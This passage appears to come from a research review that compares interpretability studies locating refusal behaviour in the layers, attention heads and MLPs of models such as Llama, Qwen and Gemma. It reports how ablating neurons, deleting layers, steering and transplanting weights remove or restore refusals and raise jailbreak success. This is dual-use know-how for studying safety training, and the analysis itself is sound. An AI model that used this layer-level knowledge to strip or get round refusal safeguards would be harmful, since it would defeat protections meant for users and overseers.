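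But the MLPs in the Qwen pair also have about seven times as many weights as the attention parts, so the MLP transplant replaces much more of the model. Zong and colleagues also transplanted the MLPs of four layers at a time, which allows a fairer comparison. Four MLPs in this model have about 815 million weights, almost the same as the 822 million in all 28 attention parts. Over the three small sets, a group of four MLPs restored between 9 and 20 of the 90 refusals, and attention restored 17. In the larger test, the groups restored between 4 and 13 of 100, and attention restored 8. When about the same number of weights were transplanted, attention restored about as many refusals as the MLPs did. The MLPs may dominate because they contain most of the model's weights.

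Neither the MLP weights nor the attention weights are enough on their own to restore all the refusals. The aligned model refused all 100 prompts when the researchers selected them, but the MLP transplant restored only 61 refusals. For the Llama pair on SGXSTest, the MLP weights restored 4 of 30 refusals and the attention weights restored none. Most of those refusals must depend on both kinds of weight together, or on weights that neither transplant includes, such as the embeddings.

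### How strong is the case for layers 8 to 11?

Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and transplanted one block at a time to find which layers' MLPs carry refusal.

| Block | Layers | Qwen pair, three sets of 30 | Llama pair, three sets of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 4–7 | 3, 3, 7 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 8–11 | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 12–15 | 6, 0, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
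| 5 | 16–19 | 3, 3, 9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 6 | 20–23 | 3, 2, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 7 | 24–27 | 1, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 28–31 | – | 0, 0, 0 |

They then ran a greedy search, which starts with the unaligned model and repeatedly adds whichever block produces the most refusals, until it has added them all. The search added block 3 first in all six combinations of model pair and prompt set. This is their main evidence that refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11.

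The margins were very small. Block 3 led by a single refusal in four of the six searches and tied with other blocks on SGXSTest in the other two. In the Llama pair's tie, no block produced any refusals. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting other answers they judged safe.

A single refusal is well within the random variation of these tests. The models' words are sampled partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In another experiment in the study, Zong and colleagues added the blocks for the Qwen pair one by one in each of the three greedy orders and counted refusals of 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. All three orders give the same model once all seven blocks are in place, but the counts for that model were 3, 3 and 6.

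The unaligned model answered the harmful prompts when the researchers selected them, but it might refuse some on a second attempt, and the researchers don't report a second run. In the larger test, transplanting the first five layers, the middle five, the last five or all the attention weights produced exactly 8 refusals each time. If the unaligned model would refuse about 8 prompts on a second attempt without any transplant, most of the small transplants had no effect.

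The agreement between searches is stronger evidence than the margins. If all blocks were equally good and the six choices were independent, the searches would agree on a first block about once in 25,000 times. The choices are not fully independent, because three searches share each pair of models, but this much agreement would still be surprising.

The larger test also supports block 3, though weakly. Block 3 restored 13 refusals, block 6 restored 11, block 2 restored 8, and the others restored between 4 and 7 each. If every block had the same 8% chance of restoring each refusal, a block chosen in advance would restore 13 or more about 6% of the time.

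Layers 8 to 11 therefore probably contribute more than other groups of four layers, but not by much. In the Qwen pair's three small sets, these layers (block 3) account for 20 of the 89 refusals that single blocks produced, or 22%, compared with 14% if all seven blocks contributed equally. Zong and colleagues describe these layers as mid-network, but they are in the lower half of both models, at a relative depth of 0.29 to 0.39 in the Qwen pair and 0.25 to 0.34 in the Llama pair. They are still mostly above the lowest layers, where removing safety neurons had a strong effect.

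Trying to narrow the location further gave erratic results. In the Qwen pair, the MLP of layer 8 alone restored 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three sets, more than any other single layer in the block. Layers 8 and 10 together restored 7, 0 and 3. On SGXSTest, layer 8 alone restored more refusals than the whole block, and adding layer 10 removed that effect. Zong and colleagues see this as evidence of interactions between layers, but with counts this low, much of the pattern could be due to chance.

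### Which half of the network?

Transplanting larger parts of the network changes which depth appears to matter most. In the Qwen pair, the second half of the network restored 44 of 100 refusals and the first half restored 24, even though the best single block, block 3, is in the first half.

In the Llama pair, the order is reversed. The first half restored 18 of 30 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, and the second half restored none on either. Shen Li and colleagues likewise got no refusals when they transferred the second half of Llama 3 8B Instruct.

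The starting models may explain the difference. DeepSeek's reasoning model had already learned to respond to users, so its lower layers may have supplied a signal that the aligned upper half could turn into a refusal. The pre-trained Llama may lack a strong enough signal, which would fit the finding that harmful and harmless prompts show no cosine gap in base models. To test this, one could transplant the same upper half into both a pre-trained Llama and one trained to follow instructions without refusing.

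Many refusals also need weights from both halves. The separate counts for the two halves of the Qwen pair add up to 68 restored refusals, and some prompts may appear in both counts, so at least 32 of the 100 refusals were not restored by either half alone. For the Llama pair on SGXSTest, the same is true of at least 26 of the 30.

### Adding more blocks

In the greedy search, refusal looks more like a mechanism spread over many layers than one concentrated in block 3. In the larger test, block 3 alone produced 13 refusals. Adding the other blocks one at a time raised the number to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, before it fell to 61 with all seven. The second block added 16 refusals, more than block 3 had produced alone, and the third added another 13. If refusal were concentrated in block 3, that block should have accounted for most of the gain, and later blocks should have added little.

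In five of the six original searches, adding a block sometimes reduced refusal. On TwinPrompt, the Qwen model refused 24 times with six blocks and 19 times with all seven. On SGXSTest, the Llama model refused 8 times with six blocks and 4 times with seven. The blocks may interfere with each other, since training adjusted them to work as a complete set.

The search method also makes a drop at the end more likely. At each step it keeps the highest of several noisy counts, which tends to be too high by chance. At the last step only one block remains, so its count isn't inflated in this way. A fall from 64 to 61 is what we would expect if the last block had no effect. The falls on the small sets are proportionally larger, but a difference of four or five refusals out of 30 could still be largely due to chance. Repeating the count for each chosen combination would settle whether the drops are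 real.

Transplanting all the MLPs also restores mistaken refusals. Zong and colleagues tested the Qwen pair on 100 harmless prompts, also chosen because the aligned model refused them and the unaligned one did not. The MLP transplant restored 33 of these refusals. Every other transplant in the larger test's component comparison restored at most 7, even that of the second half of the network, which restored 44 of the correct refusals. Counting only refused harmful prompts would therefore overstate how well the MLP transplant copies the aligned model's judgement.

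### The training method changes the profile over depth

Both of Zong and colleagues' pairs come from particular training runs, and a different method might have put refusal in different layers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the second, the sample answers began with reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was ORPO, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. The training data were similar but not identical, because ORPO needs pairs of answers.

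At each layer, they measured the length of the refusal direction relative to the average length of the activations. In Qwen3, which has 36 layers, this ratio peaked in layers 22 to 30 (a relative depth of 0.61 to 0.83) after ordinary fine-tuning and after ORPO. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. In Gemma, which has 42 layers, the five layers with the highest ratios were 27 to 31 after ordinary fine-tuning and 22 to 26 after training with reasoning. The same base model can therefore have its strongest refusal signal at different depths depending on how developers train it.

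The balance between attention and MLPs also varied. Nguyen and colleagues patched components in the five layers where patching the whole residual stream had the largest effect. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama's dominant component was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which strongly promoted refusal. In Qwen3, MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training. These results cover only late layers, so they don't contradict the MLP transplants, but they are a reason not to assume that MLPs dominate in every aligned model.

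Some of the differences may reflect how strongly each model refuses. On one set of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, attacks succeeded against Llama 34% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 7% after training with reasoning and 1% after ORPO. Comparing models with similar refusal rates would separate the effect of the training method from that of stronger refusal. The patching results are also somewhat unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Resampling the prompts also changed the ranking of components considerably for Gemma after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO.

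The training method also affected how well steering worked at different depths. Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma towards refusal, either at the five layers with the highest ratios or at the five where patching had the largest effect, which were mostly later. After training with reasoning, steering reduced successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points at the high-ratio layers and by 5.8 at the layers chosen by patching. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reductions were 8 and 4.6 points. The earlier layers may have done better partly because the steering strength was the same at every layer, which favours layers with shorter activations. But that would not easily explain why their advantage was so much larger after training with reasoning.

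## The results side by side on the same models

Two results about which layers carry refusal can contradict each other only if they concern the same model. Llama 2 7B chat, the 8B versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 7B each have enough studies for a comparison. The table below also includes *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), which applied three methods to Llama 2 7B, and *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which lists the layers at which steering makes Llama 3.1 8B refuse.

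In the third column, "readable" means that an observer can read harm or refusal at these layers, and "changes" means that intervening there changes refusal. "Needed" means that refusal depends on these layers, and "transfers" means that refusal carries over with their trained weights. An asterisk marks a model whose version, training or number of layers differs from the main model in its group (Llama 2 7B chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct). The last column rates the evidence for the location, not for the effect on refusal.

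| Model (layers) | Method and study | Question | Layers | Relative depth | Evidence for the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat (32) | Logit lens, Zhou and colleagues | readable | 16–24 | 0.50–0.75 | moderate: no such split in base models |
| Llama 2 7B chat (32) | Neuron counts, *Tripwire* | readable | 12–16 | 0.38–0.50 | moderate: last token only |
| Llama 2 7B chat (32) | Layer scaling, Shen Li and colleagues | changes | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 | weak: upper limit not reproduced |
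| Llama 2 7B chat (32) | Source of direction, Arditi and colleagues | changes | 14 | 0.44 | weak: removed from all layers |
| Llama 2 7B chat (32) | Patched heads, Arditi and Obeso | changes | 5–10 | 0.16–0.31 | moderate: sufficient, not necessary |
| Llama 2 7B chat (32) | Layer deletion, Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | needed | 4–6 | 0.13–0.19 | weak: possible general damage |
| Llama 2 7B chat (32) | Layer deletion, Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | needed | peak at 2 | 0.06 | weak: possible general damage |
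| Llama 2 7B chat (32) | Neuron removal, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | needed | first 10 | 0–0.28 | moderate: random neurons as control |
| Llama 2 7B chat (32) | Head ablation, Zhou and colleagues | needed | 2 | 0.06 | weak: depends on type of ablation |
| Llama 3 8B* (32) | Layer scaling, Shen Li and colleagues | changes | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 | weak: upper limit not reproduced |
| Llama 3 8B* (32) | Source of direction, Arditi and colleagues | changes | 12 | 0.38 | weak: removed from all layers |
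| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Source of direction, three later sweeps | changes | 9, 11, 12 | 0.28–0.38 | moderate: similar results |
| Llama 3 8B* (32) | Neuron removal, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | needed | first 16 | 0–0.47 | moderate: random neurons as control |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Feature ablation, Prakash and colleagues | needed | 2–12 | 0.06–0.38 | weak: search ended at 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Neuron counts, *Tripwire* | readable | 12–16 | 0.38–0.50 | moderate: last token only |
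| Llama 3.1 8B base* (32) | MLP transplant, Zong and colleagues | transfers | 8–11 | 0.25–0.34 | weak: at most 2 refusals in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Steering towards refusal, *C-ΔΘ* | changes | 17–24 | 0.53–0.75 | weak: one working setting |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Refusal added after a persona, Zhong and Li | changes | 22–24 | 0.69–0.75 | weak: depth and order confounded |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained* (32) | Length of direction, Nguyen and colleagues | readable | 22–27 | 0.69–0.84 | moderate: varies with training |
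| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Separation score, Chua and colleagues | readable | 25–28 | 0.78–0.88 | weak: ends at search limit |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (28) | Neuron counts, *Tripwire* | readable | 15–21 | 0.54–0.75 | moderate: last token only |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (28) | Separation score, Chua and colleagues | readable | 21–24 | 0.75–0.86 | weak: ends at search limit |
| Qwen 7B* (32) | Source of direction, Arditi and colleagues | changes | 17 | 0.53 | weak: removed from all layers |
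| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B* (28) | MLP transplant, Zong and colleagues | transfers | 8–11 | 0.29–0.39 | weak: 13 refusals in 100 |
| Qwen3 8B, retrained* (36) | Length of direction, Nguyen and colleagues | readable | 22–30 | 0.61–0.83 | moderate: varies with training |

In Llama 2, the layers necessary for refusal come first, all below a relative depth of 0.3. The layers where an intervention changes refusal come next, between 0.16 and 0.44, followed by those where harm or refusal is readable, between 0.38 and 0.75. The order is similar in the 8B Llama models, but the ranges overlap more.

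### The best agreement: the 8B Llama models

In the 8B Llama models, layer scaling, steering and weight transplants all point to roughly layers 7 to 12 as carrying safety behaviour, but the agreement is weaker when the methods are compared two at a time.

Only scaling and steering have results for exactly the same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Steering selected layer 12, the top of the scaling range of 6 to 12. Zongmin Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce that upper limit, but their peaks at 13, 16 and 28 would all keep layer 12 inside the range. The two methods are therefore compatible, but this is weak evidence that they agree because the range's upper limit is uncertain.

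The transplanted block, layers 8 to 11, lies inside the scaling range, but Zong and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1, not Llama 3. In two of the three later steering sweeps, all on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chosen layer was also in this block, and in the third it was the layer just above. This is the closest match of the three pairs, although transplanting the block produced only three refusals over 90 prompts.

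Feature ablation and neuron removal are also consistent with layers 7 to 12, but their ranges cover between a third and a half of the model, so they would be consistent with many other locations too.

### How much agreement chance would give

Suppose that one method names layers 6 to 12 of 32 and another picks one of eight fixed blocks of four layers. Blocks 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15 all share at least one layer with that range, so a block picked at random would overlap it three times in eight. For two bands that can start anywhere, the chance depends on their widths. If they have a and b layers in a model with n layers, then

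chance of overlap = (a + b − 1) / (n − b + 1)

as long as the first band isn't too close to either end. Two bands of seven layers in a 32-layer model would overlap half the time, so overlap alone is weak evidence that two methods have found the same thing.

Only one block in eight meets the stricter condition of lying entirely inside the range. A single layer picked at random falls inside the range 22% of the time. If the transplant and steering results were random and independent, both would meet these conditions about 3% of the time.

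These three methods stand out among the table's 11 results for the 8B Llama models because they agree. If each result pointed to one quarter of the network, at least three would have to point to the same quarter, whatever the methods measured. Their agreement would be fairly good evidence if someone had predicted layers 6 to 12 beforehand.

Some searches are also more likely to return middle layers. Arditi and colleagues excluded the top fifth of the layers, which alone raises the chance that a randomly chosen layer falls in layers 6 to 12 from 22% to 27%. If all searches could only return layers from the middle half of the network (8 to 23), that chance would be 31%, and the chance that a random block overlaps the range would rise from 38% to 50%. But the steering results for other models don't suggest a strong bias towards this range. Of the other 12 models that Arditi and colleagues tested,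 only two, both 70B Llama models, have a selected layer in the equivalent range, at a relative depth between 0.19 and 0.38.

Shared prompts also make the results less independent. The steering, transplant, separation-score and deletion studies all drew on AdvBench. If its requests share some feature besides harm, several methods could agree on the layers that respond to that feature. This seems less likely for the transplants, because layers 8 to 11 also came first, though narrowly, on two other prompt sets. The deletion studies point to much earlier layers, so sharing AdvBench hasn't been enough to make the methods agree.

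### Early against middle layers in Llama 2

The methods disagree most sharply about depth on Llama 2 7B chat. The table below compares four results for this model in pairs. The chance of each overlap is estimated by holding the first range of layers fixed, moving the second through every possible position, and counting how often the two share at least as many layers as they actually do.

| Pair | Shared layers | IoU | Positions with at least this overlap |
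|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling (6–14) and patched heads (5–10) | 6–10 | 0.50 | 22% |
| Scaling (6–14) and neuron counts (12–16) | 12–14 | 0.27 | 32% |
| Scaling (6–14) and 2024 deletion (4–6) | 6 | 0.09 | 37% |
| Patched heads (5–10) and 2024 deletion (4–6) | 5–6 | 0.29 | 20% |
| Patched heads (5–10) and neuron counts (12–16) | none | 0 | 100% |
| Neuron counts (12–16) and 2024 deletion (4–6) | none | 0 | 100% |

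No pair agrees better than a fairly lucky random placement would. Scaling and deletion have an IoU of 0.09, and three layers placed at random would average 0.10. With ranges this short, numbering the layers from 1 instead of 0 could also add or remove a shared layer.

Neuron removal can't resolve the difference between the deletion and scaling results. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed neurons from the bottom up, so their range always starts at the first layer. The first ten layers include all three deletion layers and four of the nine scaling layers.

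The two deletion studies don't quite agree, even though three researchers worked on both. In 2024, the highest-scoring layers were 4 to 6. In 2025, the score peaked at layer 2 and dropped sharply from layer 3 to layer 5. Different prompts may partly explain this. Zhao and colleagues chose layers for editing in 2024 with 200 prompts from a competition on detecting hidden triggers in models, while the 2025 study used AdvBench. A difference of two to four layers between methods is therefore no larger than the difference between these two uses of the same method. The gap between layers 4 to 6 and layers 12 to 16 is harder to dismiss.

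### Three methods in one study

*SoK* is the most direct comparison because it applies several methods to the same model with the same prompts. Zhao and colleagues used 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, all of which Llama 2 7B refused, and had GPT-4o judge whether each intervention produced a harmful answer.

The first method was again to delete runs of layers. For about 76% of the requests, layer 2 was in a run whose deletion produced a harmful answer. The share fell across the middle layers and was close to zero above layer 13.

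For the second method, they trained a classifier at each layer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then set to zero the entries of the layer's output, which they call neurons, that had unusually large classifier weights. The third method, a form of steering, shifted each activation by half its length in the direction from the harmful average to the harmless one. They applied both methods first to all layers, then to three groups of seven layers each.

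| Layers changed | Harmful answers, neurons set to zero | Harmful answers, activations shifted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| 2–8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12–18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22–28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |

The early group comes first in both columns, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the methods agree on early-to-middle layers, roughly 2 to 12. But the results for later layers are very different. In the deletion results, the layers above 13 play almost no role, while shifting activations in layers 12 to 18 worked nearly as well as shifting them in layers 2 to 8, and the late group wasn't far behind.

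In the neuron results, the late group clearly differs from the other two, but the early and middle groups don't clearly differ from each other. Their counts, 54 and 40 requests out of 500, could differ by chance if the two interventions affected mostly different requests. The groups may also have lost different numbers of neurons, since the classifier picked out 1.88% of the entries in layer 1 and only 0.88% in layer 3.

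The groups also account for less than half of the effect. Changing them one at a time produced harmful answers to at most 19.2% of the requests in total, compared with 46.8% when the researchers changed all layers. For at least 27.6% of the requests, the harmful answer therefore depended on changing neurons in more than one group, or in layers that no group covers.

The shift in activations is so large that it may work at almost any layer. If an activation starts at right angles to the direction and the layers in between change nothing, three shifts turn it by about 60 degrees, and each group had seven shifts. Shifting activations by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the shift alone.

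The overall success rate for deletion, 92.8%, isn't comparable with the other two because each request had many chances to succeed. A request counted as a success if deleting any run of layers produced a harmful answer. If the judge wrongly called 1% of answers harmful, its errors were independent, and the search tried 100 runs of layers per request, about 63% of requests would count as successes through errors alone. But random errors wouldn't explain a peak at layer 2.

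That peak is also puzzling given the 2023 study by the same three researchers, in which removing one layer made Llama 2 7B write strings of digits. *SoK* numbers the layers from 1 to 32, so its layer 2 should be that same layer, and a judge shouldn't count strings of digits as harmful. Either the two studies number the layers differently, or deleting a longer run of layers somehow restored readable text.

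*SoK* used the same model, requests and judge for deletion and steering, so none of these can explain why the two methods gave such different profiles.

### Reading, patching and steering together

Nguyen and colleagues also compared methods within each model. They used the same 256 prompt pairs to measure the refusal direction and to patch the residual stream, but used a sample of 250 jailbreaks for steering.

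The two measurements peaked at different layers. In Gemma 2 9B after ordinary fine-tuning, the relative length of the direction was greatest at layers 27 to 31, while patching had its largest effect at layers 37 to 41. The two sets of five layers also did not overlap after training with reasoning. Patching effects peaked in late layers in all three models, which is partly expected when patching the residual stream.

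In Gemma, steering reduced successful attacks more at the layers with the longest directions than at those selected by patching. The difference was larger in Qwen3 8B after ordinary fine-tuning, where steering reduced successful attacks by 28.2 percentage points at the first set of layers and 10.8 at the second. But steering at the first set also destroyed Qwen's accuracy on general-knowledge questions, so some attacks may have failed because the model could no longer write a useful answer. The Gemma comparison is more trustworthy because that model's accuracy stayed stable.

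Steering reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy so much that the researchers didn't compare the two sets of layers on it. In the version given ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at the lower steering strength and to zero at the higher one. The patching results still conflict with other work on Llama. After both ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, patching had the least effect around layer 12, the layer that two steering studies chose as the best source of a refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues trained their own models from the base version, so the conflicting results come from different weights, but they are still a reason not to treat patching and steering as interchangeable.

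Research on other behaviours gives no general rule. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of facts that change over time, compared the two methods across the layers of four models. The correlation between their effects was −0.67, −0.82 and −0.98 in three models and zero in the fourth. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which uses vectors that make a model perform a given task, patching and steering worked best at largely the same layers.

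Zongmin Li and colleagues ran SNIP, Wanda and the neuron test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but compared each method only with itself. Measuring the overlap between methods on these three models would be a good first step towards a wider comparison.

### Qwen

Most of the Qwen results in the table lie in the upper half of the network. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeated the cosine comparison on Qwen 2.5 7B and found that the gap begins to widen in the middle layers. *UpSafe°C* (2025) used probes and also found safety signals concentrated in a few intermediate layers, with similar results across datasets.

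The transplanted block, layers 8 to 11, is the exception because it is entirely below both the *Tripwire* range and the separation-score range. However, transplanting the second half of the network restored more refusals than transplanting the first half in the larger test, which points to higher layers.

Zong and colleagues also started from a different model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. *UpSafe°C* reports that probes give less consistent results on such models than on ordinary instruction-tuned ones, so it uses the layers found in the instruction-tuned versions. Nobody has shown that those layers are also right for the reasoning models, so the conflict could come from the model as much as from the method.

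### Attention against the MLP

The other sharp conflict is over whether attention or the MLP carries more of the safety behaviour within each layer. In Llama 2 7B chat, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found 77% of their safety neurons in attention. The transplants by Zong and colleagues favoured the MLP in every comparison, although the MLPs contain most of the weights.

Results on the same models add to the evidence for the MLP. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that ablating 0.1% of MLP activations lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 34% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 87% to 2% in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the answers stayed coherent. But a score for how fully the answers complied with harmful requests rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models, compared with 31% in the Qwen models. Many of the lost refusals in Llama must therefore have become answers that weren't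 much more harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues found no single pattern in whether attention heads or MLPs had larger effects. In their ORPO-trained Qwen3, one MLP had an effect of 0.48 on refusal, compared with 0.19 for the strongest attention head. In Gemma after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, heads and MLPs had similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47.

In Llama 2, removing the safety neurons, most of which are in attention, broke refusal, yet giving the chat model the base model's attention weights hardly affected it. Refusal may therefore need attention components that the model already had after pretraining, while safety training made its decisive changes in the MLPs. This explanation would reconcile the two sides, and one could test it by restoring the base model's values in only the attention safety neurons, then in only an equal number of MLP safety neurons, and comparing how many refusals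 the model loses in each case.

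## Why sound experiments can point to different layers

Some conflicts between methods probably come from small samples or weak controls. Others may arise because the methods measure different properties of the same computation. A small numerical model can show what each method would find.

### A toy model

Suppose that only four layers of a 32-layer model affect refusal:

- Layer 5 writes a harm signal h, which is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one.
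- Layers 14 and 15 each read h and add 3h to a refusal signal r, which therefore reaches 6 for a harmful request.
- Layer 28 reads r and pushes the answer towards "I cannot". The push equals r, up to a maximum of 3.

The three signals lie at right angles in the residual stream. The refusal score is the push minus 2, and the model refuses if the score is positive. A harmful request has a push of 3 and scores 1, while a harmless one has a push of 0 and scores −2. Pretraining produced layers 5 and 28, and safety training changed only layers 14 and 15.

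| Method | Result | Layers it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | perfect from layer 5 upwards | 5 |
| Size of the difference between harmful and harmless | 1 after layer 5, 3.2 after layer 14, 6.1 after layer 15 | 14 and 15 |
| Steering with each layer's full difference vector | score of 1 at every layer from 5 upwards | no particular layer |
| Steering with the same vectors cut to length one | refusal only at layers 5 to 13 | 5 to 13 |
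| Patching one layer's output into a harmless request | score of 1 for each of the four layers | 5, 14, 15 and 28 |
| Ablating one layer | refusal lost without layer 5 or 28 | 5 and 28 |
| Direct contribution to the words of refusal | only layer 28 contributes | 28 |
| Weight difference | only two layers changed | 14 and 15 |

Every row is a correct measurement of the same model. Ablating layer 14 changes nothing, because layer 15 still brings r to 3 and layer 28 can't use more than that. But patching layer 14's output into a harmless request has the full effect, because it also brings r to 3, which is enough for a refusal.

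The two steering rows differ only in how the researcher sets the strength. The difference vector at layer 20 contains a lot of r and little h, so scaling it to length one leaves r at about 1, which is too little to cause a refusal. At layer 10 the vector is pure h, which layers 14 and 15 amplify. The second sweep therefore points to the layers below 14, although the model's decision to refuse forms in layers 14 and 15.

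### Chains in real models

The closest real example of such a chain is in Frank's analysis of Qwen3 8B, a 36-layer model. The signal that a request is sensitive forms at layers 15 and 16, the "gate" head is in layer 17, and the strongest amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23. The head with the largest direct contribution to the output is in layer 35. These stages run from a relative depth of 0.42 to 0.97.

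Each method ranked the heads differently. The gate ranked 149th out of 1,152 by direct contribution on 24 pairs of prompts, and 292nd on 120 pairs. When Frank instead weakened the detection direction in one head at a time, a head in layer 22 came first and the gate came sixth. The gate came first only when he swapped activations between paired prompts. He ran that test on just ten heads that had scored well in the weakening test, so he could have missed a better candidate. Swapping the gate's activation also closed only 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts in one direction and 0.3% in the other.

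Other evidence supports a late stage that mostly affects wording. When Khindkar and Povarova switched off harm-related features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, some answers changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. The 50 late neurons in Qwen3 4B had much the same effect. Such layers would look important in a study that counts stock refusals, but would make little difference in one that uses a judge to count harmful answers. This may be why deleting late layers had so little effect in Llama 2, where GPT-4 models judged the answers.

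### What patching and ablation measure

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree in this way without any error. In his idealised model, several components each add an amount to the residual stream, and a weighted sum of the stream determines the answer. If a component's activation is a on one prompt and b on the other, and its weight in the sum is β, then

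effect of patching = β × (a − b)

effect of ablation = −β × (activation on the prompt being tested)

Patching depends on the difference between the two prompts, and ablation on the activation's whole size. Neither puts a limit on the other.

The formulas also suggest why ablation so often points to early layers. Suppose a component activates at 10 on harmless requests and 11 on harmful ones, perhaps because it helps the model identify the topic. Patching it shifts the sum by β, while ablating it on a harmful request shifts it by 11β. If early layers contain many such components, ablation will rank them highly.

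The effects of real components don't simply add up, and Khemais tested how much this matters in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, the idealised model's predictions were worse where components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 combinations suggested a clear threshold below which the predictions could be trusted, but the other 25 didn't support it.

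### Self-repair

In the toy model, layer 15 does the same thing whether or not layer 14 is there. Researchers have also found components that change their contribution after an ablation, an effect they call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts asking for facts. They ablated one layer's attention or MLP by replacing its output with the output it produced on another prompt. They then compared the total effect of the ablation with the part's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's score. Since ablation also disrupts later layers, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers it was smaller.

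Ablating an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of what was lost. The later compensation matched a layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where one explained 92% of the variance in the other.

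Compensation also varied with depth. Ablating early layers had a large total effect even though those layers had almost no direct effect. If refusal follows the same pattern, ablating one layer at a time will make early layers look more important than later ones that contribute just as much, because the model compensates for more of the loss when a later layer is ablated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They define

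self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

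Part of the effect comes from the final rescaling. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream vector, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

Another part of the apparent repair comes from components that were already offsetting the head's effect before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and it looks as if something had repaired the other 0.7.

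Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is the general explanation. They had four models judge statements true or false, and changed the activations of the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. In Llama 3 8B Instruct this was a single neuron in layer 18. They then weakened the signal in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions. In 68 cases the contribution changed in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on only when the signal is weak enough would stay flat and then jump. Fifty-two of the 68 opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them.

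This is the best current account of self-repair, but it covers only one task and one answer token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 for writing words about truth or falsity, so the ratio of opponents to supporters may not hold for a wider selection.

### Does refusal repair itself?

There is less evidence of self-repair in refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of refusal in reasoning models, lists self-repair among the limits of ablating attention heads, citing Rushing and Nanda. In the most direct test, Prakash and colleagues ablated some features and found that others, which had been inactive on a harmful request, became active.

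A further experiment in that study suggests that the features form a chain, in which some activate others, as much as a set of backups. Prakash and colleagues used a model that accounts for pairs of features to find more features related to the first set. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating only the new features led to harmful answers on 330 of 372 requests. It also switched off an average of 12% of the active features in the first set and weakened the others by 81%. If the two sets had been backups for each other, refusal should have survived the loss of one. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the new features led to harmful answers on only 3% of requests and did not weaken the first set, which fits the backup explanation better.

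Frank's results are evidence against active compensation. After he ablated the gate head, the contributions of most of the later heads he tested fell, whereas self-repair would have made some of them rise. Yet the behaviour hardly changed. Phi-4-mini refused 30 of 30 requests both before and after he ablated its gate, and still refused 18 after he intervened on 26 heads in several layers. Refusal may therefore survive because the model has more strength than it needs, as in the toy model, where r is 6 and only 3 of it counts.

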